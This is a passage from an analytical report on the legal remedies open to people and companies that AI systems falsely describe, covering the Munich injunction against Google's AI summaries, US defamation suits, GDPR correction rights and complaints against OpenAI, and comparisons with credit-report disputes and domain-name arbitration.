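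Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, and for the purposes of that motion it assumed that an AI answer can be defamatory. Companies normally raise an immunity as early as possible because it can spare them the expense of gathering evidence. The omission suggests that Google had little confidence in the defence, at least for answers like these, though it does not settle the law.

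European law has a similar protection. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for it if the company does not know it is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out. Google relied on this protection in Munich, and the court's ruling is the most detailed yet on whether it covers AI.

### 128 days in Munich

The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary for that search answered "Yes". It stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps and kept changing its name, and it advised readers to be extremely careful. The official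 German text, LG München I (2026), reproduces the summary.

Google's AI had conflated the publishers with two unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about another business, and the warning did not mention the publishers at all. The English translation of the judgment, Munich Regional Court I (2026), gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first output |
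|---|---|---|
| 20 January | The publishers record the first false summary | 0 |
| 26 January | A second version adds invoices for telephone calls that never took place | 6 |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyer writes to Google, which replies the same day that it cannot process the complaint and points to a web form | 13 |
| 10 February | A search still produces a similar summary | 21 |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information | 35 |
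| 23 April | The court hears both sides | 93 |
| 28 May | The court grants the injunction | 128 |

The publishers sent their complaint again through the web form, as Google had asked. Google asked for more information 22 days after the first letter, and the false claims kept appearing in the meantime. A claimant who waits for slow replies can also lose the chance to get a quick court order. Munich judges generally refuse interim orders to applicants who have known about a violation for more than about a month, because waiting suggests that the matter is not urgent.

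The summaries later changed to warn users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that its system had corrected itself and that an injunction was no longer necessary. The court disagreed because the summaries varied from one search to the next and Google could not rule out that the old claims would return. Google had also not signed a declaration promising to pay a penalty if they did, which is how a defendant in Germany normally shows there is no risk of repetition.

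The text was already gone before the injunction, so the injunction's value lies in the threat of a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of Google's managers. Google must decide how to prevent a recurrence, and both filters and model editing have their difficulties. The court also refused to limit the injunction to Germany, because courts elsewhere in the EU recognise such decisions.

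### Why Google's defences failed

German law distinguishes between making a statement and only helping to spread it, and a search engine normally does the latter. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine has to act only after a complaint alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that people need search engines to find anything online, and that the operator cannot investigate what a page says because it has no contact with whoever wrote it.

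The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI summaries. Users can already navigate the internet with ordinary links. Google can also check a summary without contacting any author, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. Here, that comparison would have shown that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other two companies. Google's AI had written its own text with its own structure, and only Google could influence how it worked. The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement, so the protections for hosts and search engines did not apply.

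The court also considered the consequences of deciding otherwise. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing false about them. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, it could leave the summary in place whenever the falsehood took some effort to detect, and the publishers would have nobody to sue. This is probably the most persuasive part of the judgment, because it applies whenever any AI system conflates or invents facts.

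Google also argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. German courts had already rejected a similar argument from newspapers. A publisher is liable for a false statement on its front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The Munich court treated the AI summary the same way because it was complete in itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be of little use if people had to check every link.

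American courts have taken more notice of warnings, although the outcome depends on the facts. ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI defeat Walters's claim. In Keene's case, Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's, 2026). Judge Durkin could not dismiss the claim on that ground because the parties disagreed on whether a warning had appeared. Adams also left the question for later. Volokh thinks a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. He quotes OpenAI's warning that made-up answers can become more dangerous as models improve, because users learn to trust them.

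### What the Munich court assumed to be false

The court banned eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, but it did not establish that all of them were untrue. For the supposed link to the two other companies, it had a sworn statement from the German publishers' and booksellers' association. For the claims that the publishers ignored customers, failed to unlock paid content and demanded payment twice, it relied on the burden of proof, which German law places on whoever states a damaging fact about another. Google submitted negative reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, but the judges held that reviews by unknown people did not prove anything, and treated the claims as false for the purposes of the case.

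Some of those customers may have been telling the truth. Their reviews remain online, but Google's AI can no longer present the same complaints as fact. None of the reviewers took part in the case, and Google had limited reason to spend money finding them and collecting their evidence. A court can therefore also wrongly order a removal, particularly in urgent proceedings, which leave little time for evidence. But the same burden of proof protects people like Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer, since a German court would not ask him to prove that the murders never happened.

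The court was more cautious with less harmful statements. It refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency. This would not seriously damage a business, so the burden of proof remained with the publishers. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in an unethical manner, holding that neither summary contained it and that Google was not responsible for conclusions readers drew themselves. But in the official German text (LG München I), the first summary ends with almost the exact wording of that claim.

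Opinions normally have strong protection in Germany, and the judges accepted that "known for dubious business practices" was partly an opinion. They still banned it because its factual basis was false. They also gave it less weight than a person's opinion because an algorithm had produced it and nobody held it.

### Other German courts and the appeal

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that Google intends to appeal. The publishers can enforce the injunction in the meantime. The case will probably never reach the Federal Court of Justice, which does not hear appeals in interim proceedings. The parties could still have a full trial on the same claims.

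The Higher Regional Court in Hamm decided a different case under unfair competition law on 12 May 2026, and that decision can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees the Hamm and Munich decisions as part of a pattern that began with two rulings in September 2025. In Frankfurt, an association of doctors argued that Google was abusing its market power through an AI summary about a cosmetic operation. The court accepted that a false summary could be unlawful on that basis, but refused an order because it did not consider the summary false when read as a whole. In Hamburg, the campaign group Campact won an order against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated that Campact received taxpayers' money.

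None of these courts accepted that a provider can escape responsibility because a machine wrote the words. But they applied different laws, and Frankfurt rejected the claim before it, so calling this a pattern may be a little strong. The Munich ruling is the most useful for other claimants because Google defended itself at a hearing and the judges answered its arguments one by one.

### Repeating a falsehood after notice

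In the United States, the greatest obstacle for a public figure is proving that a person at the company knew the statement was false. Volokh's solution is to look at what the company does after someone reports the error. Walters failed because knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes in general is not the same as knowing that one answer is false. A complaint that identifies the statement and shows that it is false gives the company that knowledge. If the company then lets its system repeat the statement, the fault lies in a human decision, so the claim doesn't depend on what the AI knew. Volokh wrote on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that Starbuck's allegation about Google's executives and lawyers might be enough to show actual malice by the company.

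The rule would protect providers from liability to public figures for errors that nobody had reported, and give them a good reason to read their complaints. The Munich court similarly suggested that a provider's duty to check a summary might begin only with a complaint, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. It rejected the further condition that the violation must be obvious.

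The main objection to liability after a complaint is over-blocking. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an American appeals court held that Section 230 protects an online service even after it receives a complaint. The judges feared that a service facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever people complained about, true or not. The same could happen with AI, because the easiest response to a fraudster's letter denying a real conviction is to filter out the fraudster's name.

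Volokh's rule is narrower than the one the *Zeran* judges feared, because a complaint does not prove actual malice by itself. American courts have long accepted that people routinely deny true accusations, so a company that investigates a denial and reasonably concludes that the accusation is true has not acted with actual malice. But investigating takes a skilled employee's time, so nobody would have much reason to keep a true statement up, even though the law would allow it.

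It can also be hard to decide whether a later answer repeats the same falsehood. The 22 statements about Starbuck include four claims that he took part in the Capitol riot, which a provider could easily recognise as one claim. The accusations of sexual assault varied more, referring to "multiple women", at least eight women, or women in the music industry. On 17 October 2025 Google's AI made a new false claim, that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google could not have learned from a letter about the assault claims that the shooting claim was also false. An instruction never to attribute crimes to Starbuck would have stopped both, but a similar instruction about Keene would also hide his actual conviction.

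European courts have faced this problem with social media. In 2019, in a case that an Austrian politician brought against Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order the removal of posts equivalent in meaning to one ruled unlawful, as well as identical ones. The message must be essentially unchanged, and the host must not have to assess the differences itself. This works for posts that repeat an insult with a few words altered, but less well for an AI that can replace one false claim of a conviction with another, where the wording, the crime and the supposed victim may all change. German injunctions also cover statements with the same core, but someone still has to decide what the core is, and the claimant may have to return to court for that decision.

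### What a court provides and what it costs

The Munich publishers got a binding ban after 128 days but no money, because they had applied only for an injunction. American courts can award compensation, but they are reluctant to ban statements, especially before a trial has established that they are false. An American claimant who mainly wants the false answers to stop has to hope that the threat of damages persuades the provider to correct them.

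Courts can compel people to produce evidence, which neither a complaint form nor a panel that decides on written submissions can do. In American cases, the two sides must exchange documents and answer questions under oath before trial, a stage called discovery. Starbuck may learn from Google's records how many people received the false statements, something Hood never found out about ChatGPT. Discovery can also hurt the claimant. In *Walters*, discovery showed that the only known reader had not believed the answer. Starbuck's lawyer has admitted that identifying the two people who approached Starbuck about the accusations may be a problem.

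Published judgments also help people who never sue. A German firm falsely described in a Google AI summary can cite the Munich decision in a letter to Google, whose lawyers will know how a court is likely to rule. Providers can likewise cite *Walters* when the reader saw a warning and did not believe the answer. Settlements such as Meta's and arbitration such as Battle's produce no published judgment that others can cite.

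Suing is expensive. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Starbuck needed nine months to defeat a motion to dismiss, and Keene's case has gone more than a year without a trial. The parties expect that trial to last about a week, according to another Mealey's report, *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025). German courts are quicker and divide the costs according to how much each side wins. Google has to pay 80% of the publishers' legal fees, and each publisher pays 10% of the court costs, but the publishers had to hire a lawyer and take the financial risk before they knew the outcome. That may be worthwhile for an online bookseller when a summary calls it a scam, but someone who suspects and cannot prove that a landlord has read a false answer has much less reason to take the risk.

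## What does data protection law let a misdescribed person demand?

A misdescribed person has to prove less under data protection law than under defamation law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can demand that a company correct false information about them without showing that anyone read it, that it harmed them or that the company was at fault. A request is free, the company normally has a month to reply, and a public regulator can order it to comply. But the regulators are slow. Two complaints against OpenAI over false ChatGPT answers were each still open more than a year and a half after filing. An Italian court has also annulled the only GDPR fine that OpenAI had received.

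### What the GDPR provides

Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not it is true. ChatGPT's false claim that Holmen murdered his children is therefore personal data about him. The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a chatbot's answers, the controller is normally the provider.

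Even before anyone complains, Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, "having regard to the purposes" for which it uses the data. A provider could argue that a chatbot's purpose is only to produce plausible text. OpenAI made a similar claim about its models to Canadian privacy regulators, who apply laws that also link accuracy to purpose. The regulators replied that OpenAI allowed people to use ChatGPT for much more than that. Accuracy matters little in a wedding speech, but a false answer can do serious harm when someone is assessing a job or housing application.

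Providers also point to their warnings that answers may be wrong. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The task force concluded that such measures help prevent misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

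Article 16 gives the person a right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 17 gives a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as when the controller uses the data unlawfully. Article 17 exempts data needed for freedom of expression and information. This exemption is the main protection for true statements that somebody wants removed.

Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of data can require the controller to restrict how it uses the data for as long as it needs to check them. The controller may still store the data but generally may not show them to anyone. A chatbot provider would have to take the disputed statement down before establishing whether it is true. This could help Holmen within days, but a fraudster who disputes a real conviction could also keep it hidden until the provider has checked it.

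Article 12 gives the controller one month to act on a request. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the controller has received many, but it must tell the person within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and mention the right to complain. It can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request, and it can reject requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

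Article 19 requires the controller to pass a correction on to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Providers store many of their users' conversations, so in principle they could notify a landlord or employer who received a false answer, which an injunction or award of damages would not automatically do. But to find these recipients, providers would have to search their users' private conversations.

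Under Article 77, anyone dissatisfied with the reply can complain to the regulator in the country where they live or work, or where the violation took place. They need no lawyer. If the regulator does not update them on the complaint within three months, they can take the regulator to court. They can also sue the controller directly. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

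Companies have none of these rights over information about themselves, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The Munich publishers could not have used it against Google, and neither could a European company in Wolf River Electric's position. A director whom an AI system falsely calls a fraudster can ask for a correction, but the firm has to rely on defamation or unfair competition law.

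### A birth date and a murder

Both complaints come from noyb, a Vienna organisation that brings privacy cases on behalf of individuals. The first concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, only block it for certain prompts. On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator.

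noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows how the months went by. The Austrian regulator tried to mediate in May. In June OpenAI sent the complainant a reply to a request for access to their data, which noyb considered incomplete. In September the regulator decided that the case was not Austria's alone. A complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator received it on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb had filed it.

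Ireland is responsible because OpenAI's European office is in Dublin. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European office, and that regulator leads cross-border cases in consultation with the others.

The second complaint concerned Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT described him as serving 21 years for murdering two sons, aged 7 and 10, and attempting to murder a third. The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. On 20 March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, fine-tune its model to stop such errors, and pay a fine. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.

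By then ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, because OpenAI had enabled it to search the web when users ask about people. OpenAI said publicly that the complaint concerned an older version, which web search had since improved. noyb replied that the false data might still be in the model, that a company is not allowed to hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally, and that Holmen had no way to check. In November 2026, noyb still listed the case on its website as pending, with the Irish regulator in charge.

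| Complaint against OpenAI | Filed | With the Irish regulator | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to training data (Netherlands) | October 2023 | April 2024 | Closed as settled, May 2025 |
| Wrong birth date (Austria) | April 2024 | January 2025 | Pending after 19 months |
| Holmen (Norway) | March 2025 | By June 2025 | Pending after 20 months |

The Dutch complaint is the only one of the three with a known outcome. In June 2023 the complainant asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used for training, and complained when the reply was inadequate. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) shows that the regulator first wrote to OpenAI almost six months after receiving the case. OpenAI answered three weeks later.

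OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person, and that searching for an identifier such as an email address would not find every passage about someone. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The complainant wrote that they were still dissatisfied but did not reply when the regulator then asked whether they accepted the outcome. The regulator treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn.

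Most cross-border complaints in Ireland end in a settlement. Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 208 were concluded in 2025, 163 of them amicably and six by formal decision. A settlement can give a person what they wanted, but it rarely decides a disputed legal question, such as whether a provider may hide a false statement instead of correcting it.

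### Does the model itself contain personal data?

noyb's objection to blocking assumes that there is personal data in the model to correct. In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that there is none. A model splits text into tokens, which are usually smaller than words. The German sentence for "Mia Müller has lied" breaks into pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts numbers that describe how these pieces relate to each other, and the model keeps those numbers without storing the sentence.

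The Hamburg regulator then considered rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. Each of these points to a particular person or to something a person owns, whereas a fragment such as "Mü" does not. Researchers have made models reproduce passages from their training text, but this takes expertise, and confirming the result requires access to the training data. Under the court's rulings, a means of identifying somebody does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort.

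The regulator concluded that people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. It also concluded that a company can lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it.

Binns and Edwards call these arguments misleading and in places plainly wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treat "Müller" as a single token. More importantly, a model's representation of a token depends on the words around it, so "Müller" identifies one footballer after "Thomas" and another after "Gerd". Turning text into numbers does not make it anonymous, since computers store everything as numbers and encrypted text remains personal data for anyone with the key. The Hamburg paper had already objected to this comparison on the grounds that a key restores the whole of an encrypted text, whereas nothing restores the whole of the training data. That is true,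 but a person can be identifiable from a single sentence, so Binns and Edwards have the stronger argument.

They also concede that if the training data contains no Mia Müller, and the model writes that she lied only because it has associated both "Mia" and "Müller" with liars, the statement may not refer to anyone. An invented accusation may therefore leave no stored falsehood to correct. The output is different, because a user who asks about Holmen by name and home town gets a statement about Holmen, wherever it came from, and both sides accept that the GDPR covers outputs.

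Later positions fall between the two. The Swiss law firm VISCHER, in *Language models with and without personal data*, argues that a model contains only the few personal details that it memorised because they occurred often in training, and that retrieving them depends on the prompt. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each one separately. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone, using any means reasonably likely to be used, could extract personal data about the people in its training data or obtain it through ordinary questions. In July 2025 Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), began a consultation on AI models from the premise that they can reproduce personal information word for word.

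Under the Hamburg view, a person can demand only that a provider stop the false output, and each company running the model answers only for its own chatbot, so Holmen might have to write to every one. If the model itself contains the data, the provider may have to change the model, and the methods for doing so often fail when someone rewords the question or asks in another language. Binns and Edwards therefore suggest a proportionality test, under which the effort a provider must make depends on how serious the harm is. Under the EDPB's opinion, a regulator that finds unlawful training can even order the model deleted.

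### How OpenAI handles a correction request

The most detailed account of OpenAI's procedure comes from Canada, where the federal regulator and three provincial ones published findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 6 May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already retired the models, in July 2024 and April 2025.

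A person sends OpenAI a request through a web portal or by email. OpenAI asks for links to the conversations and enough detail to show that the statement is false. It checks that the information relates to the person asking and that the model produces it. If so, it considers the circumstances of the case, including whether the person is a public figure. It may then try to fine-tune the model. If that is not possible, it adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist, which filters both questions and answers.

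The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that OpenAI might find it almost impossible to guarantee that a false statement would never return, and that blocking might be the only alternative, but it objected to OpenAI's identity check. If OpenAI cannot verify that the information relates to the person complaining, it neither corrects nor blocks the information, and OpenAI produced no figures on how often this happens. The check is meant to stop people from tampering with information about others, but people with common names find it hardest to pass and are also especially likely to be confused with someone else. People who hear of a false answer from someone else, as Brian Hood did, may also have no link to the conversation.

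OpenAI has since added two measures. After a correction request, it can prompt the model to search the web whenever a user asks about that person. For public figures, it can block a single false detail without blocking the rest of the answer, which would have avoided the error message that hid Hood's record as a whistleblower. The regulators saw this as an improvement but reported no test of its reliability. Searching helps less if little about the person is online.

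The procedure also relies on OpenAI itself to check against wrongful removal. OpenAI may refuse to remove accurate information about celebrities and politicians, whom it generally identifies by whether they have a Wikipedia page. The regulators did not get enough evidence to judge whether this works. No one represents the users who would lose access to a true statement.

Canada's federal regulator found the complaint about correction justified but "conditionally resolved", because of the new measures and OpenAI's commitment to keep improving them. Quebec's regulator reached the same conclusion on individual rights. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators found a more basic problem, that OpenAI had trained its models on data scraped from the web without the consent their laws require and could not obtain that consent afterwards.

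### The fine that a court annulled

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted faster than any other European regulator. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Binns and Edwards report that the Garante's reasons included ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate.

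The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) cites the lack of an adequate legal basis for training and a failure to inform users properly as violations. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for not reporting the March 2023 breach and not checking users' ages, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. Chiara (2025) lists the accuracy principle among the violations, but the court's later summary of the decision omits it.

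On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI because the Garante had no power to make it. The Irish regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Italian proceedings began. The Garante argued that the violations it punished were complete before that date and that it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the lead changes before a final decision. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

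ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls this a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine was the only final GDPR enforcement action over generative AI in Europe. Even if it had survived, it would have given little guidance on correcting a false answer. The judgment mentions one exception that could matter to people like Holmen. In urgent cases, a national regulator can still order provisional measures against a company that another country supervises, for up to three months under Article 66.

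To speed up the regulators, the EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 that gives them 15 months to investigate cross-border cases, with up to 12 more for complex ones. It applies from April 2027. That would be quicker than the handling of Holmen's complaint, but 15 months is far too long for someone whose rental application depends on the outcome.

In the same month, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR itself in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would count as personal data only for an organisation that can reasonably identify the person. Companies could also refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal does not amend the right to correction, but a provider could use the narrower definition to argue that the numbers in its model are not personal data for that provider. In February 2026 the EDPB and the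 EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition.

### California's right to correct

Two American laws also let people dispute false information held by companies. These laws and the GDPR each have a different rule for what happens when the company cannot determine whether the information is true.

| Law | Time to answer | If the truth remains unclear | Can the person sue? |
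|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 1 month, up to 3 | Restricted use while the company checks | Yes |
| California's privacy law | 45 days, up to 90 | The company weighs the evidence and may delete | Not over a refused correction |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | 30 days, up to 45 | The credit bureau must delete | Yes |

California's right to correct took effect in January 2023 and covers larger businesses. Under the state's regulations, a business must consider all the circumstances, including the kind of information and where it came from. If the business is not the source of a statement and has no documents to support it, the person's word may be enough. This rule would help Holmen, but it might not apply, because a provider whose system invented an accusation is arguably its source. A business can reject a request if it has a reasonable, documented belief that the request is fraudulent or abusive.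 It can also delete a disputed statement instead of correcting it if doing so does not harm the person.

California's law excludes much publicly available information, so a provider might refuse a request about a claim its system took from a news report. An invented accusation fits the exclusion less well, because it was never public. California disagrees with Hamburg on whether models can contain personal data. Since January 2025, its statute has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) had raised the possibility of such a divide when the Hamburg paper appeared. Individuals depend on the state's privacy agency and attorney general to enforce the right.

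### Thirty days to check a credit report

Credit reporting has a much longer history of quick corrections. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three large American credit bureaus, collect lenders' records of how people repay their debts and sell them to companies deciding on loans, housing or jobs. Like an AI provider, a bureau distributes statements about millions of people it has never met. Some of the people who complain are victims of errors, and others want to remove accurate records of debts they failed to pay.

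Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a person can dispute an entry in their credit report free of charge. The bureau must notify the lender that supplied the entry within five business days, and the lender must investigate and report back. The bureau has 30 days to complete its reinvestigation, or 45 if the person sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. A lender that fails to reply therefore loses the dispute, even if the debt is real.

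The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tested the accuracy of credit reports in a study it sent to Congress in 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people review almost 3,000 of their own reports and dispute what looked wrong. About 26% found at least one error that could matter to a lender, and 21% got at least one report changed. For 5% of all participants, the change raised their credit score enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

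Four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change. This suggests the procedure works for many people, but some of the changed entries may have been accurate, because the bureaus also delete what lenders fail to confirm. The participants also had expert help. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 of them whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and almost 70% still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong.

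Later evidence suggests that many investigations are superficial. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, sued Experian, alleging that it ran sham investigations, passed disputes on to lenders without all the relevant information and accepted improbable replies. The same month the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million after finding that it had ignored documents people sent in and had let deleted errors return to reports. By law, a bureau may restore a deleted entry only if the lender certifies that it is accurate, and the bureau must tell the person within five business days. An AI provider could not copy this rule directly, because a chatbot's sentence has no lender to certify it and the provider may not notice that the sentence has returned.

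The system also attracts people with bad claims. Credit repair companies charge customers to dispute negative entries in bulk, often with form letters, in the hope that a lender will miss the deadline. Bureaus may legally drop frivolous disputes, but they have to decide which ones are frivolous. Victims of identity theft have a faster route: a bureau must block an entry within four business days of receiving an identity theft report and proof of identity. In 2022 the FTC sued a Texas credit repair company, Turbo Solutions, alleging that it had filed false identity theft reports to get genuine debts removed.

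Bulk filing also harms people whose complaints are genuine. In a January 2022 report, the CFPB examined complaints about credit reports that it had forwarded to the three bureaus. The bureaus reported giving some relief in almost 25% of cases in 2019 but in less than 2% in 2021. They often declined to answer properly when they suspected that a third party was behind a complaint, and the CFPB criticised them for relying on speculation. These figures come from the bureaus' own descriptions of their replies and do not show how many complaints were justified. But this approach let the bureaus deal with the volume with little effort, and a person who used a letter copied from the internet to dispute a real error could look just like a credit repair company's customer.

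## How does domain name arbitration decide in weeks, and how well does it decide?

Anyone can dispute a credit record for free, and the credit bureau investigates its own records, whereas under the UDRP the complainant pays for an outside panel to decide. Panels issued 8,476 decisions in 2025 (Domain Name Wire, *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025*, 2026). A decision usually comes about two months after the complaint (GigaLaw, *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*). In the third quarter of 2025, panels ordered a transfer to the complainant in 93.3% of decisions (Domain Name Wire, *UDRP decisions up 10% in Q3*, 2025). This win rate is hard to interpret, because good panels facing clear cases and biased panels facing doubtful ones could both produce it.

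### From complaint to transfer order in 40 days

Paul Mulholland is a freelance journalist who wrote an exposé of a pornography studio in New Jersey. In April 2022, while he was working on it, somebody registered paulmulholland.com and four similar domain names and used them for websites that attacked him. Three more names followed in 2025. Mulholland blamed people connected with the studio. According to Domain Name Wire's *A porn studio, an expose, and the limitations of UDRP* (2026), the sites alleged that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which he says he attended as a reporter. He filed a UDRP complaint over all eight names, and the decision, Forum's *Paul Mulholland v. Tony Castro* (2026), gives these dates:

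| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Mulholland files the complaint and pays the fee | 0 |
| 20 January | The registrar, the company that registered the names, confirms who holds them | 4 |
| 26 January | Forum sends the complaint to the holder | 10 |
| 17 February | The deadline for an answer passes | 32 |
| 18 February | Forum appoints a panelist | 33 |
| 25 February | The panelist orders the transfer of all eight names | 40 |

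ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, set out the procedure in its *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999). A complainant must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark they have rights in, that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith. Registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit counts as bad faith, and so does using it to draw in customers who mistake the site for the trademark owner's. A holder can defend the name by showing that they had already used it for a genuine business, that people commonly know them by it, or that they are making fair or non-commercial use of it.

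The complainant chooses one of five dispute centres approved by ICANN to run the case. The two busiest are the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, and Forum, in the United States. The complainant also chooses between one panelist and three, and normally pays the whole fee. If the complainant asks for one panelist, the respondent can insist on three by paying half the cost.

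ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013) give the registrar two business days to lock the domain name and confirm the holder's details. The registrar may not tell the holder about the complaint until the lock is in place, so the holder cannot transfer the name. The website stays online. The arbitration centre then sends the complaint to the holder by email, post and fax, and the holder has 20 days to respond, or 24 on request. In a case with one panelist, the centre should appoint them within five days of the response or the deadline for it, and they have 14 days to decide. There is normally no hearing, and neither side can force the other to hand over documents. The panelist decides from what the parties have sent and gives written reasons, which the centre publishes.

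The holder of the Mulholland names did not respond. In such cases the panelist decides on the complaint alone, but can still reject unsupported claims. Mulholland had never registered his name as a trademark, so the panelist, Alan Limbury, first had to decide whether he had trademark rights without registration. Limbury held that Mulholland had acquired them by working as a journalist under that name since 2017, and cited a 2002 case about the novelist Michael Crichton. Domain Name Wire's writer had told Mulholland that he would probably lose on this point. Limbury then found that the holder knew who Mulholland was and had used the names to publish defamatory material about him.

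A panel can only cancel or transfer a domain name. It cannot award money or order anyone to take down a text. Before carrying out the decision, the registrar waits ten business days, during which the losing holder can sue the complainant. If the holder sues, the registrar does not cancel or transfer the name until the lawsuit ends. The complainant must accept in advance the jurisdiction of a court either where the registrar has its main office or at the holder's registered address.

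### Why the registrar complies

UDRP panels have authority only through contracts. Every registrar that ICANN accredits to sell .com names has adopted the UDRP and includes it in the agreement that each customer accepts when registering a name. Holders therefore agree, often without reading the terms, to answer complaints from strangers. Complainants accept the rules by filing. The registrar takes no part in the argument and is not liable for the outcome, so it has little reason to resist a decision. An AI provider would have more reason to resist, because the complaint would be about its own product.

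The remedy is easy because a domain name has a single official record of who holds it. Changing that record gives the new holder control of the website and email addresses for every visitor, and the old holder cannot undo the change. Nobody has to edit any text. An AI model has no comparable record for its provider to change.

But the order covers only the names listed in the complaint. Domain Name Wire reported that soon after Mulholland won, people associated with the studio registered new domain names that included his middle initial, E, and put the same websites back up. He could file and pay again for each new set of names, but to stop his opponents from using his name at all, he would have to go to court.

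### A faster procedure that few people use

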